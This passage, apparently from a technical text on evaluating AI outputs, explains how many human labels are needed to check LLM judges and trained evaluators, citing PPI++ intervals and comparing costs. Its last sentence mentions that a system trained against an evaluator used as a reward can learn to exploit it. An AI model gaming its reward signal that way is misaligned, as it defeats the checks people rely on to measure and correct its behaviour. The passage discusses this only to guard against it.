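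When there are millions of answers, the number of human labels doesn't have to grow with them. With the judge in the example above, 400 labels give a PPI++ interval of about ±3.1 points for any very large set, and halving that interval takes 1,600. A prompted judge needs other labels only for tuning, but every answer it judges costs money. A trained evaluator is cheaper to run, and an LLM can supply most of its training labels, but people still need to label the random sample used to check it. An evaluator used as a training reward needs a new sample from time to time, because the system being trained can learn to exploit it.
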